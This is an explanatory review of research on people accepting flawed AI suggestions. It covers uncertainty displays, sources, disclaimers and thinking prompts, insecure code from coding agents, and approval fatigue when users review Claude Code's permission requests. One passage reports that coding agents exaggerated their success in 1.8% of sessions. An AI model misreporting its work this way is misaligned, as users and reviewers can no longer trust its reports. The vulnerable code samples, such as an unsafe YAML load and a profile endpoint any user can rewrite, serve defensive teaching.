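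Setting the error rate high gives researchers more chances to see how people respond to errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people each answered six questions with the assistant available, for a total of 2,700 answers. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong, so there were about 1,350 such chances. At an error rate of 2% there would have been 54, and people would have opened the chat for only about half of those. To find out whether people accept a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, researchers would need several large groups with different error rates. Qazi's trial had two error rates, but one was zero, so that group had no planted errors to accept.

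## Experiments that change how suggestions are presented

Researchers can test whether presentation changes what people accept by showing the same answer plainly, with doubtful words in red, with links to sources or under a warning. They have to include right answers as well as wrong ones, because otherwise they can't tell whether a display helps people spot errors or makes them reject more suggestions, right or wrong.

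Suppose people see 100 right suggestions and 100 wrong ones in each of three displays:

| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain display | 80 | 60 |
| Display that causes selective rejection | 80 | 40 |
| Display that causes general rejection | 60 | 40 |

With both changed displays, people accept 20 fewer wrong suggestions. With the last display, general rejection, they also accept 20 fewer right ones, so overreliance falls but underreliance rises. This loss is easy to overlook in experiments where half of the suggestions are wrong. If an assistant were wrong one time in ten, people using the last display would accept 20 fewer wrong suggestions and 180 fewer right ones out of 1,000.

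### Marking the doubtful parts

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and calculates a probability for each one. An editor can mark the tokens that had a low probability. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues compared this method with marking the tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

Thirty employees of a large technology company each repaired three faulty Python programs written by Codex. One program had no marks, one had marks on low-probability tokens and one had marks on likely edits. The researchers counted a token as a likely edit if at least four of six other programmers had changed it when fixing the same program. Both methods marked about the same amount of code.

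One program was supposed to write a number in base 7 but added a zero to every result. This simplified version, for whole numbers from zero upwards, has the same fault:

```python
def to_base_7(num):
    digits = ""
    while num > 0:
        digits = str(num % 7) + digits
        num = num // 7
    return digits + "0"
```

Ten in base 7 is 13 (one seven and three ones), but the function returns 130. In the original program, the edit-based method marked only the unwanted "0". The probability-based method marked words such as `if`, `else` and `return`, which were correct. A token can have a low probability because the program could sensibly continue in several ways.

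Participants left 35% of the tokens likely to be edited unchanged when the editor marked them, compared with 54% when it didn't. The probability-based marks made little difference (74% with marks and 77% without). A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that participants kept about 87% of the rest of the code with or without the edit-based marks. The edit-based marks therefore seem to have led people to change more of the marked code without rewriting more of the rest.

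The benefit to the finished code is less certain. Participants passed 50% of the tests with edit-based marks, 38% with no marks and 30% with probability-based marks, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.145). Many participants also ran out of time under the ten-minute limit for each task.

These marks came from people who had already repaired the same programs, so an ordinary editor could not produce marks this good. They also show only the flaws that programmers notice. Deleting the "0" from the function above corrects its output for every number except zero, for which it now returns nothing. In the experiment, three of the nine people with edit-based marks on this task submitted code that passed the tests but failed on an untested case, as did three of the ten with probability-based marks and two of the eleven with no marks. A vulnerability that all six of the earlier programmers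 missed would have had no mark, which might have made it look safe.

Probabilities worked better for facts about cars. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people compared vehicles using a search tool built on GPT-3. Two versions of the tool showed a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or less. On a question the tool tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly with plain answers, compared with 58% and 53% with the two coloured versions. Accuracy on routine questions did not change. People seem to have rejected wrong answers selectively, although the evidence covers only one type of error. A measurement has one right value, so a low probability may be a better sign of a mistake in a measurement than in code.

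Marking individual words in medical answers had the opposite of the intended effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw the less probable words shaded red accepted 89% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% for people who saw plain answers. The shading did not improve their accuracy.

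Other groups saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer or a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. Neither reliably changed how many answers people accepted, but people who saw the diagram did fewer web searches. The researchers suggest that the diagram helped people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would be useful if the scores were reliable, but models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

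### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues asked 308 adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. An invented assistant called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web.

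| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone made them accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). This is the best evidence of selective rejection in any of these experiments. But when the assistant gave both an explanation and sources, people accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when it gave neither.

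Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still accepted its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open the links, so this comparison does not show how much reading the sources helped.

The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader could use them to catch the error. Invented or irrelevant sources would help less but might look just as reassuring. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

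Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. But they accepted about 73% of the wrong answers with no explanation, so the contradictions did little more than cancel out the persuasive effect of having an explanation.

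The contradictions arose by chance in answers to three questions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment also can't show whether people would reject a right answer because of a contradiction in its explanation.

### Wording that expresses doubt

An assistant can also express uncertainty in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with medical questions. People who saw expressions of uncertainty, particularly in the first person, relied less on the assistant's wrong answers and answered more accurately themselves. As Villavicencio and colleagues describe the results, "I'm not sure, but" worked better than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

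The improvement in accuracy means that people gained more by rejecting wrong answers than they lost by rejecting right ones. They may still have become more likely to reject answers in general, since that would also improve accuracy if enough of the answers were wrong. The benefit in practice would also depend on whether an assistant expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. If it begins every answer with "I'm not sure", the phrase doesn't help people decide which answers to check.

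### General warnings

A general warning is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so readers have to work out for themselves which answers to reject. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared such a warning with two other changes in an experiment with about 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admissions test, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. They also estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars.

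One group saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice, with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. Another saw low-probability words highlighted. A third saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so they had to infer the answer. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
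|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer seems to have made people more selective. They followed less wrong advice and slightly more right advice, and the ratio of right to wrong advice followed rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Highlighting words and withholding the answer each made people follow less advice, both right and wrong. The drop was larger for wrong advice, but neither change improved the ratio significantly. No change to the display significantly raised the share of questions people got right.

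The disclaimer's advantage disappeared in the jar task. It made people less likely to move almost all the way to the suggested number, both when the advice was helpful (from 47% to 39%) and when it was unhelpful (from 32% to 21%). That looks more like a general rejection of advice. The result on the logic questions is therefore weak support for warnings, especially since the researchers tested three displays on two kinds of task.

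The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change people's awareness more easily than their behaviour. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results on the logic questions, where the disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio.

A more specific warning can also reduce reliance. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that writers relied less on an assistant's suggestions when they were told about values that an AI might hold. But lower reliance does not show whether the writers rejected the flawed suggestions.

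Welzel and Vincent built a writing page that shows people, as they write, how closely their text matches the AI suggestion. Four people tried it, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused. Welzel and Vincent did not measure whether participants caught more errors.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

People who form their own answer first have something to compare with the assistant's. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, all participants answered before seeing the advice, because the researchers thought that showing it with the question would make participants less engaged and inflate overreliance. The experiment had no group that saw the advice straight away, so it can't show whether the researchers were right.

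Answering first did not prevent overreliance. People who saw ordinary advice still switched to wrong answers on the logic questions 56% of the time when the advice disagreed with them. They also ignored about a third of the correct advice. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right at first and 46% after the advice. They could have reached 62% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the assistant's.

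According to *First Impressions* (2026), participants in many experiments on AI advice make a judgement, receive more information and then judge again. This makes it easy to see who changed their mind, but it cannot measure the effect of answering first, because everyone does so.

The evidence for code is even less direct. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which novice programmers reasoned through a problem step by step before the assistant revealed its code. This was the most effective technique tested, but the aim was to help people learn. The study does not show that professionals would accept fewer flaws if they planned a function before seeing a completion.

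### Prompts that make people think

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt people and make them think before they continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a pause can stop someone from acting on a first impression. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, these features reduced overreliance on AI advice compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or complex.

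Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts of this kind on AI plans, which list the steps an assistant would take. In their January 2026 paper, 214 people reviewed plans and finished drafts for five writing projects. GPT-4o had produced the material in advance, so everyone judged the same text.

The plans for a library notice and a persuasive essay were sound. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for reorganising council minutes lacked an essential step, and the plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, including their flaws.

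After reading each plan and draft, participants rated how ready the work was. One group then only clicked a button to proceed. A second group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A third chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. The last group did both exercises. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers used to decide whether each person had accepted a flawed plan or rejected a sound one.

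| | No prompt | Assumptions | What-if | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 45 | 50 | 59 |
| Overreliance | In between | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Underreliance | Highest | Lowest | Second highest | Second lowest |
| Overall accuracy | Third | First | Last | Second |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the assumptions and what-if groups differed significantly from each other, in both overreliance (p = 0.008) and overall accuracy (p = 0.04). No groups differed significantly in underreliance. The published test statistic and group sizes imply that the gap in overreliance was at most about 20 percentage points. The test seems to treat each person's three judgements of flawed plans as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

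None of the prompts significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the result could also mean that the what-if prompt made people worse. The assumptions group had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance, as we would expect if people were rejecting mainly the flawed suggestions, but a larger experiment would have to confirm the pattern.

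An appendix contradicts the main results. After adjustment for the participants' backgrounds and the tasks, its accuracy rates are 33% for assumptions, 42% for both prompts, 52% for no prompt and 58% for what-if, which reverses the order in the main text. It also reports that people did better on the flawed plans, while the main text reports that they did worse. The simplest explanation is that the analysis counted mistakes as correct answers, in which case the true figures would be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, respectively.

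Even then, it would remain unclear how the assumptions group compares with the group without a prompt. The appendix gives p = 0.002 for the difference in one analysis and p = 0.33 in another that adjusts for multiple comparisons.

People rated the combination of both prompts as significantly more helpful than either one alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. The combination also took more mental effort than the assumptions prompt, and the extra effort did not clearly make people better at finding flaws.

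When Tao's students had to write a reason for each decision, they accepted fewer flawed suggestions but no fewer sound ones. This is clearer evidence of selective rejection than Ghosh's study provides. Tao's students had to judge each suggestion, while Ghosh's participants thought about one or more steps and could miss a flaw in another.

### Completions, chat answers and whole changes

None of these experiments showed people the same flawed code both as an inline completion and as a chat answer. In the closest comparison, by Oh and colleagues, more developers accepted planted flaws from a chat-style generator than from a completion tool, but some of the completion tool's users may never have seen the flaws.

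Welzel and Vincent compared complete answers with outlines but planted no errors, so their study provides little evidence about how presentation affects the acceptance of flawed suggestions. Chat assistants usually give longer answers than completion tools, so the difference in acceptance between the two could come from length, interruption or the effort of copying. To separate these effects, researchers would need to give developers identical suggestions and vary only the presentation.

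The effect of reviewing changes one at a time is also uncertain. People can reject some changes and keep others this way, but about a third of the students in Tao's study still accepted everything.

If one of a coding agent's changes has a flaw, a reviewer who can only approve or reject the whole batch must either accept the flaw or lose the good changes. Reviewing each change separately solves that problem, but the reviewer may miss a flaw in how the changes work together. For example, one change might remove a permission check because another was supposed to add it elsewhere.

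Some agents show a plan for approval before they start. Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 people review plans and drafts, and five concentrated on the draft first. Prompts led people to return to steps they had skipped. The initial focus on drafts suggests that some users would approve an agent's plan without reading much of it, but the participants were reviewing finished writing, not deciding what an agent should do next.

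Someone who works with an agent may also have to make such decisions all day, whereas most people finished the experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* in about ten minutes. The paper acknowledges that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

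## Tests of models and records of real code

The experiments described so far recorded what people did with suggestions. Two other kinds of study don't record that decision. Some researchers give a model programming tasks and check its code for flaws, which gives a rough estimate of *q* in the error equation, the chance that a suggestion is flawed. Others look for flaws in AI-written code that people have already accepted into real projects.

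### Copilot in 89 risky scenarios

The first large test came soon after GitHub released Copilot in 2021. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious way to continue would create a vulnerability. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each and got 1,689 usable programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

In the 54 scenarios based on common software weaknesses, 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top suggestion, which it offers by default, was vulnerable in 24 scenarios. In one scenario, Copilot had to turn three random numbers into text. Its top suggestion used `sprintf`, like the student's shopping list code, and set aside 32 characters for each number, although one can need 47.

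The surrounding code also made a difference. When Pearce and colleagues asked for a check on whether a user was a moderator, 11 of 22 programs had a password or other secret written into them. After the team added lines that loaded the database password from outside the program, only one of 22 had a secret written into it.

The researchers chose scenarios where mistakes were likely, so the 40% is not the share of all Copilot's suggestions that were vulnerable. They looked only for the weakness each scenario was designed to provoke, so they may have missed others. They also did not check whether the code worked.

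### Veracode's 56% pass rate

The security company Veracode has since tested more than 100 models. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average pass rate at 56%, almost the same as the year before. Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in code, so it benefits if companies worry about such flaws.

The test has 80 tasks in which a model completes a block of code that it could write safely or unsafely, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result. The best of the 11 new models, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. Pass rates vary widely from one type of weakness to another. The 2025 figures here come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*.

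| Weakness | Pass rate, 2025 | Pass rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% |

Log injection lets an attacker write false entries in a program's records. The same models would have averaged much higher on a test with more SQL tasks and fewer log tasks, so the 56% depends heavily on Veracode's choice of tasks.

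Veracode also reports averages of 51% for specialised coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones. Both are below 56%, so they cannot combine to give that average and must cover a different set of models or tests.

For *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), Veracode tested models without security instructions, agent tools or human review. Nearly all the code they wrote was free of syntax errors, but such code can still fail to do what it should.

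### Attacks on code written by agents

Two tests of newer models working as coding agents, both from October 2026, had very different results. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities. Six agents then had to rewrite the missing code, which was a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, from a description that did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and then attacked it while it was running.

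The agents produced working code in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and was secure, at only 25.1%. GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked in 89.1% of the tasks and both worked and was secure in 24.7% of them, so about 72% of its working programs were open to attack.

In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports archives of data in YAML, a text format. It wrote 207 lines of Java and 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a bug with damaged archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it read the uploaded text like this:

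```java
new Yaml().load(text)
```

In the version of the library used here, this call creates any kind of object the file names, which an attacker can exploit to run code on the server. Kimi-K3's program failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol passed by restricting the library to simple data:

```java
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)
```

A user who saw the 33 successful checks would have had good reason to think the agent had been thorough.

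The agents did best on memory errors, where 34% of attempts produced code that was working and secure. They almost never succeeded when safety depended on an unstated rule. Only 0.7% of attempts succeeded when the program had to withhold sensitive information, and 2.4% when it had to refuse to fetch certain internet addresses. Such omissions are also easy for a reviewer to miss.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of programs that both worked and were secure rose to 46.2%, and two other agents improved by 16 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. People often leave such a sentence out, as most of the developers in Mousavi's trial did.

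Several of the researchers work for Alibaba. The company's model Qwen3.8-Max was among those tested and also helped write the tasks. The model ranked in the middle, so it had no obvious advantage.

The other October test gave a much better result. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, five times each. The agent was asked only for working code, but 86.7% of its programs were both working and secure. For six tasks, the code was insecure all five times, so trying again would not have helped. Asking for security as well raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2%, but fewer programs worked, and the share that both worked and were secure rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%.

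The choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap between 25% and 87%, since Wu's six agents were within nine points of each other. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities in large projects where the fix had changed many files and lines. Results also vary in the wider literature. In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, a review of 24 studies, Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) found both improvements and risks.

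Neither test shows that agents write less secure code than people. All of Wu's scenarios came from vulnerabilities in real software, so the original code would score zero. The agents may also have memorized some of that code. When security experts examined 120 failed attempts, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's published code along with its flaw. In a new project, the agents would have no original code to copy.

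Nobody reviewed the agents' code in either test, so neither shows how many of the flaws users would have caught.

### AI-written code on GitHub

Finished projects show which flaws got past the people who accepted the code, but researchers first have to identify the AI-written code. For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched comments and project descriptions for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot". They found 733 files with AI-written code, mostly from 2022 and 2023, of which 672 involved Copilot.

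They ran two scanners on each file and checked the warnings by hand. The AI-written code had at least one weakness in 200 of the files (27.3%, which they round to about 30%). The rate was 29.5% for Python and 24.2% for JavaScript.

Not all of these weaknesses were vulnerabilities. The most common type, with 114 of the 628 cases, was using random numbers that an attacker might predict. That is dangerous for a password but harmless for a dice roll in a game, and about 16% of the Python files were games. Seven other cases were "dead code", which never runs.

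Many of the problems were easy to repair. Fu and colleagues gave Copilot Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, a sample of files with 295 weaknesses. It fixed 19.3% of them when told only to fix the code, and 55.5% when also given scanner warnings. The developers could have run the same free scanners before accepting the code, though nobody knows how many did.

A larger study, Schreiber and Tippe's *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), found fewer problems. They found a recognised weakness in 12.1% of the AI-generated code they scanned. They used only one scanner, CodeQL, and 39% of the files they collected were documentation. If the 12.1% is a share of all the files, the rate among files that weren't documentation would be about 20%.

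Both studies depend on developers who said they had used AI, and those developers may not be typical. Many of the files in Fu's study came from small projects with few followers, where perhaps nobody else reviewed the code. Neither study compared the code with code the same people wrote without AI, so they cannot show the net effect of using it.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Unlike a scanner warning, which may never matter, a disclosed vulnerability has been confirmed. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 disclosed vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical. One, in a program called MyTube, let people gain administrator powers without logging in.

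Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains that the tracker starts with the change that fixed a vulnerability, uses the project's history to identify the change that introduced it, and searches that change for an AI tool's signature. A language model then checks whether the change caused the vulnerability.

This method misses many cases. Only 24% of the 46,831 security notices in the database had a fix to trace. An agent may sign its changes, but a programmer who accepts an inline completion or copies code from a chat usually leaves no signature. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the notices with a fix, but because of these gaps that figure is a poor measure of how much AI contributes to vulnerabilities overall.

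The monthly count of disclosed vulnerabilities linked to AI-generated code rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The count could have risen because agents became less safe, because people used them more, or because more agents signed their work. To calculate a rate and compare it with that of human code, researchers would need to know how much AI-written code was in use and how often comparable human code leads to a disclosed vulnerability.

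### Projects before and after adoption

Some researchers get closer to the net effect by tracking projects before and after they adopt an AI tool. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) did this for open-source projects that adopted Cursor. According to the summary in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), the projects sped up only temporarily, but automated warnings about their code rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. Another study, of projects that adopted coding agents, found about 18% more warnings and 39% higher complexity.

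The study of agents used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in projects that adopted the tool with changes in projects that had not yet adopted it. If warnings rose from 100 to 150 among adopters and from 100 to 120 among the others, the method would attribute 30 of the adopters' 50 additional warnings to the tool, because the other 20 would probably have appeared anyway.

This comparison works only if the two sets of projects would have developed in the same way without Cursor. A team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build something large and complicated, in which case the warnings would have risen anyway. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* raises the possibility of selection bias in comparisons between projects that adopted Cursor at different times. The increases were slightly smaller for later adopters, who had access to Cursor's agent, but this could be because the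 models had improved or because different kinds of teams were adopting Cursor.

Most such warnings concern bugs and maintainability rather than security. The number of warnings in a project can also rise just because the project has more code. These studies are still better evidence of the tool's net effect than a count of flaws in AI-written files, because they estimate what would have happened without the tool.

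### What users of coding agents keep

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 coding agent sessions from developers who agreed to share them. The sessions came from more than 700 public projects, and the researchers matched them line by line with the code that developers saved to each project.

Of all the code the agents wrote, 59.4% survived into the saved version. Users chose not to keep most of the rest. After about 46% of their requests, users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, 65.0% of its output survived, which could mean the code was better or the users were less careful.

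The 59.4% acceptance rate covers all code, good and bad. Users may have deleted sound code because they changed their minds, or kept flawed code because it ran. Users also had to judge some misleading reports from the agents. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents exaggerated their success in 1.8% of the sessions.

The team also scanned each project before and after every change, an approach that separates new problems from old ones. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses the same approach.

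| Who wrote the saved code | Share of sessions | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| User only | 25.0% | 0.12 |
| User and agent | 33.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent, more than 99% | 41.1% | 0.47 |

Code written almost entirely by agents had nearly four times as many new warnings per line as code written by users alone. But the rate for all code was only 0.13, which is possible only if the agent-written group supplied no more than about 6% of the lines. That group accounts for 41% of the sessions, so the other groups must have saved far more lines per session. Very large changes often include copied or automatically generated files, where a scanner may find little, so some of the gap could come from the kinds of files people saved rather than how safely they wrote code.

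The users also chose when to let the agent write everything, perhaps for quick experiments where security hardly mattered. They were all early adopters willing to publish their sessions, so they may differ from company programmers.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these requests, though it acknowledges that most are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic published the figure while arguing for fewer requests, so it had a reason to present human review as ineffective.

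A 97% approval rate does not measure how well a user checks an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and the user refuses 30. Those 30 could include all five dangerous requests or none of them. An approval is an error only if the action was wrong, and ordinary logs do not record whether it was.

Anthropic also ran a test with commands it knew to be dangerous. According to the blog Hyrax, people stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands and accepted the other 86%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker stopped 89% of the same commands, though a full comparison would also need the number of harmless commands that people and the checker each blocked.

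The decline fits the attention explanation, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue". But people who approve quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth request, and testers may take more risks than they would with their own files.

Users approve plans less readily than permission requests. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Approving a plan is a single decision about the whole task, while a permission request interrupts work already under way. Users may have rejected some plans only because they wanted something different, so the 39% figure does not show how well people spot a flawed plan.

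Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that some developers use a setting that skips all permission checks, but does not say how many. Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, lets Claude Code make permission decisions itself while safeguards check its actions. People who use it will approve fewer actions themselves, so researchers will have to look for errors in the finished work instead of counting approvals.

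## What surveys, interviews and incidents add

An approval log shows what someone clicked, but not whether they read the code first. In surveys, people report what they check, and a few researchers have watched people check. When a mistake becomes public, it is sometimes possible to work out who had read it beforehand.

### What developers say about checking

In October 2025 Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers and who had used AI at work in the past year. It asked how far they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", where committing means saving code to the project's history. Of the respondents, 48% agreed completely, 27% agreed somewhat and 14% disagreed. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) says that only 48% always check AI-assisted code before committing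 it, but the survey did not ask how often people check. Those who agreed somewhat presumably skip some checks, perhaps only on one-line changes.

The statement also does not define what counts as a check. The programmer in the opening example tested the note search before accepting code with an injection flaw, and so could have agreed completely with the statement.

Sonar's claim that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code to work has a similar problem, because the 96% includes people who somewhat agreed that they trust it. Two other results are more informative. Of the developers surveyed, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said AI-generated code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, compared with 27% who said it takes less. If people check less when checking is harder, as the maze experiments suggest, developers should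 miss more flaws in code that takes more effort to review.

A 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about code review at their companies. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Only 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI code and applied them consistently.

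In the same survey, 47% said their organisation relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. Such a review can catch some flaws but miss whole categories of others. For example, when Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review its own work, it missed the three flaws that every Gmail program shared.

The largest of these surveys is by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Its 2025 edition had 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag (2026). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output, down from 43% a year earlier, while the share using or planning to use AI rose from 76% to 84%. Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to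 see the survey. Lower trust also doesn't necessarily mean that programmers check AI output more.

Stack Overflow also has an interest in the answer, since AI assistants now compete with it. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 staff at one technology company for *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* and found that some had replaced Stack Overflow with AI. The researchers work for IBM, which sells its own coding assistant. They also reviewed 35 earlier surveys, each with between 10 and 17,420 participants, and found that only four covered quality assurance. Most dealt with productivity or single tasks such as generating code.

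### Trust in completions and in chat tools

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people (214 students and 24 developers) before running an experiment with planted flaws. The survey took place before coding agents were common. Of the participants, 50.8% said they always or often trusted code from completion tools, but only 12.2% said the same of tools that generate code from a description, such as ChatGPT.

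In the experiment that followed, a different group of developers accepted more of the planted flaws from the chat-style generator than from the completion tool. Although programmers are generally suspicious of chat tools, this group still used the suggestions from one.

The higher trust in completions may also have been reasonable. Most of the survey's completion users relied on IntelliSense in VS Code, which typically fills in something short, such as a function name. That is much easier to check than a whole encryption routine.

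People were poor judges of their own security skills. In the survey, 81.5% said they had some experience of computer security, but when Oh and colleagues asked them to find the vulnerable lines in two pieces of code, only 8.4% got both right. Self-reported experience correlated only weakly with quiz scores (0.18). Yet people who reported experience were more willing to trust AI-generated code, perhaps because they expected to spot any problem.

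Participants mostly gave whether the code worked as their reason for trust or distrust. Only three of the 238 gave security as a reason for distrust. The developers interviewed after the experiment had similar priorities.

### Fourteen engineers at work

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared what engineers said with what they did. They interviewed 15 professional engineers with one to five years of experience, then watched 14 of them use Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 14 chose to add a way for users to update their profiles, set up a new project, or fix a bug that mixed up users' uploaded files, and one tried all three. The instructions did not mention security.

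The engineers sounded careful in the interviews. Most rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10. One said he treated the assistant like a junior colleague whose work he had to check, and said he read its code before running it. Several said they were stricter with code that customers would use than with experiments.

None of the 14 then mentioned security in their first request to the agent, although they had just discussed it in an interview. The abstract and several other passages in the paper report none, but one passage gives the number as 12. Only two participants found security problems that the task had not pointed out. Few participants in the trials by Perry and Mousavi mentioned security in their requests either, so this is one of the more consistent findings about programmers.

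One of those two engineers noticed a flaw in the profile task immediately. The task called for code that accepts a user's ID, display name and bio, and Gemini's answer worked roughly like this:

```python
@app.post("/update-profile")
def update_profile():
    data = request.get_json()
    user = get_user(data["user_id"])
    user.display_name = data["display_name"]
    user.bio = data["bio"]
    save(user)
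    return {"status": "ok"}
```

The function changes whichever profile the request names. If Ana sends Ben's ID, she can rewrite Ben's profile. A test in which Ana updates her own profile passes, as it did with the note search. The remedy is to ignore the ID in the request and use the one the server stored when the person logged in:

```python
user = get_user(session["user_id"])
```

The task's instructions listed the ID among the data to accept, which made this mistake more likely. An engineer who compared the code with the instructions would have found that they matched.

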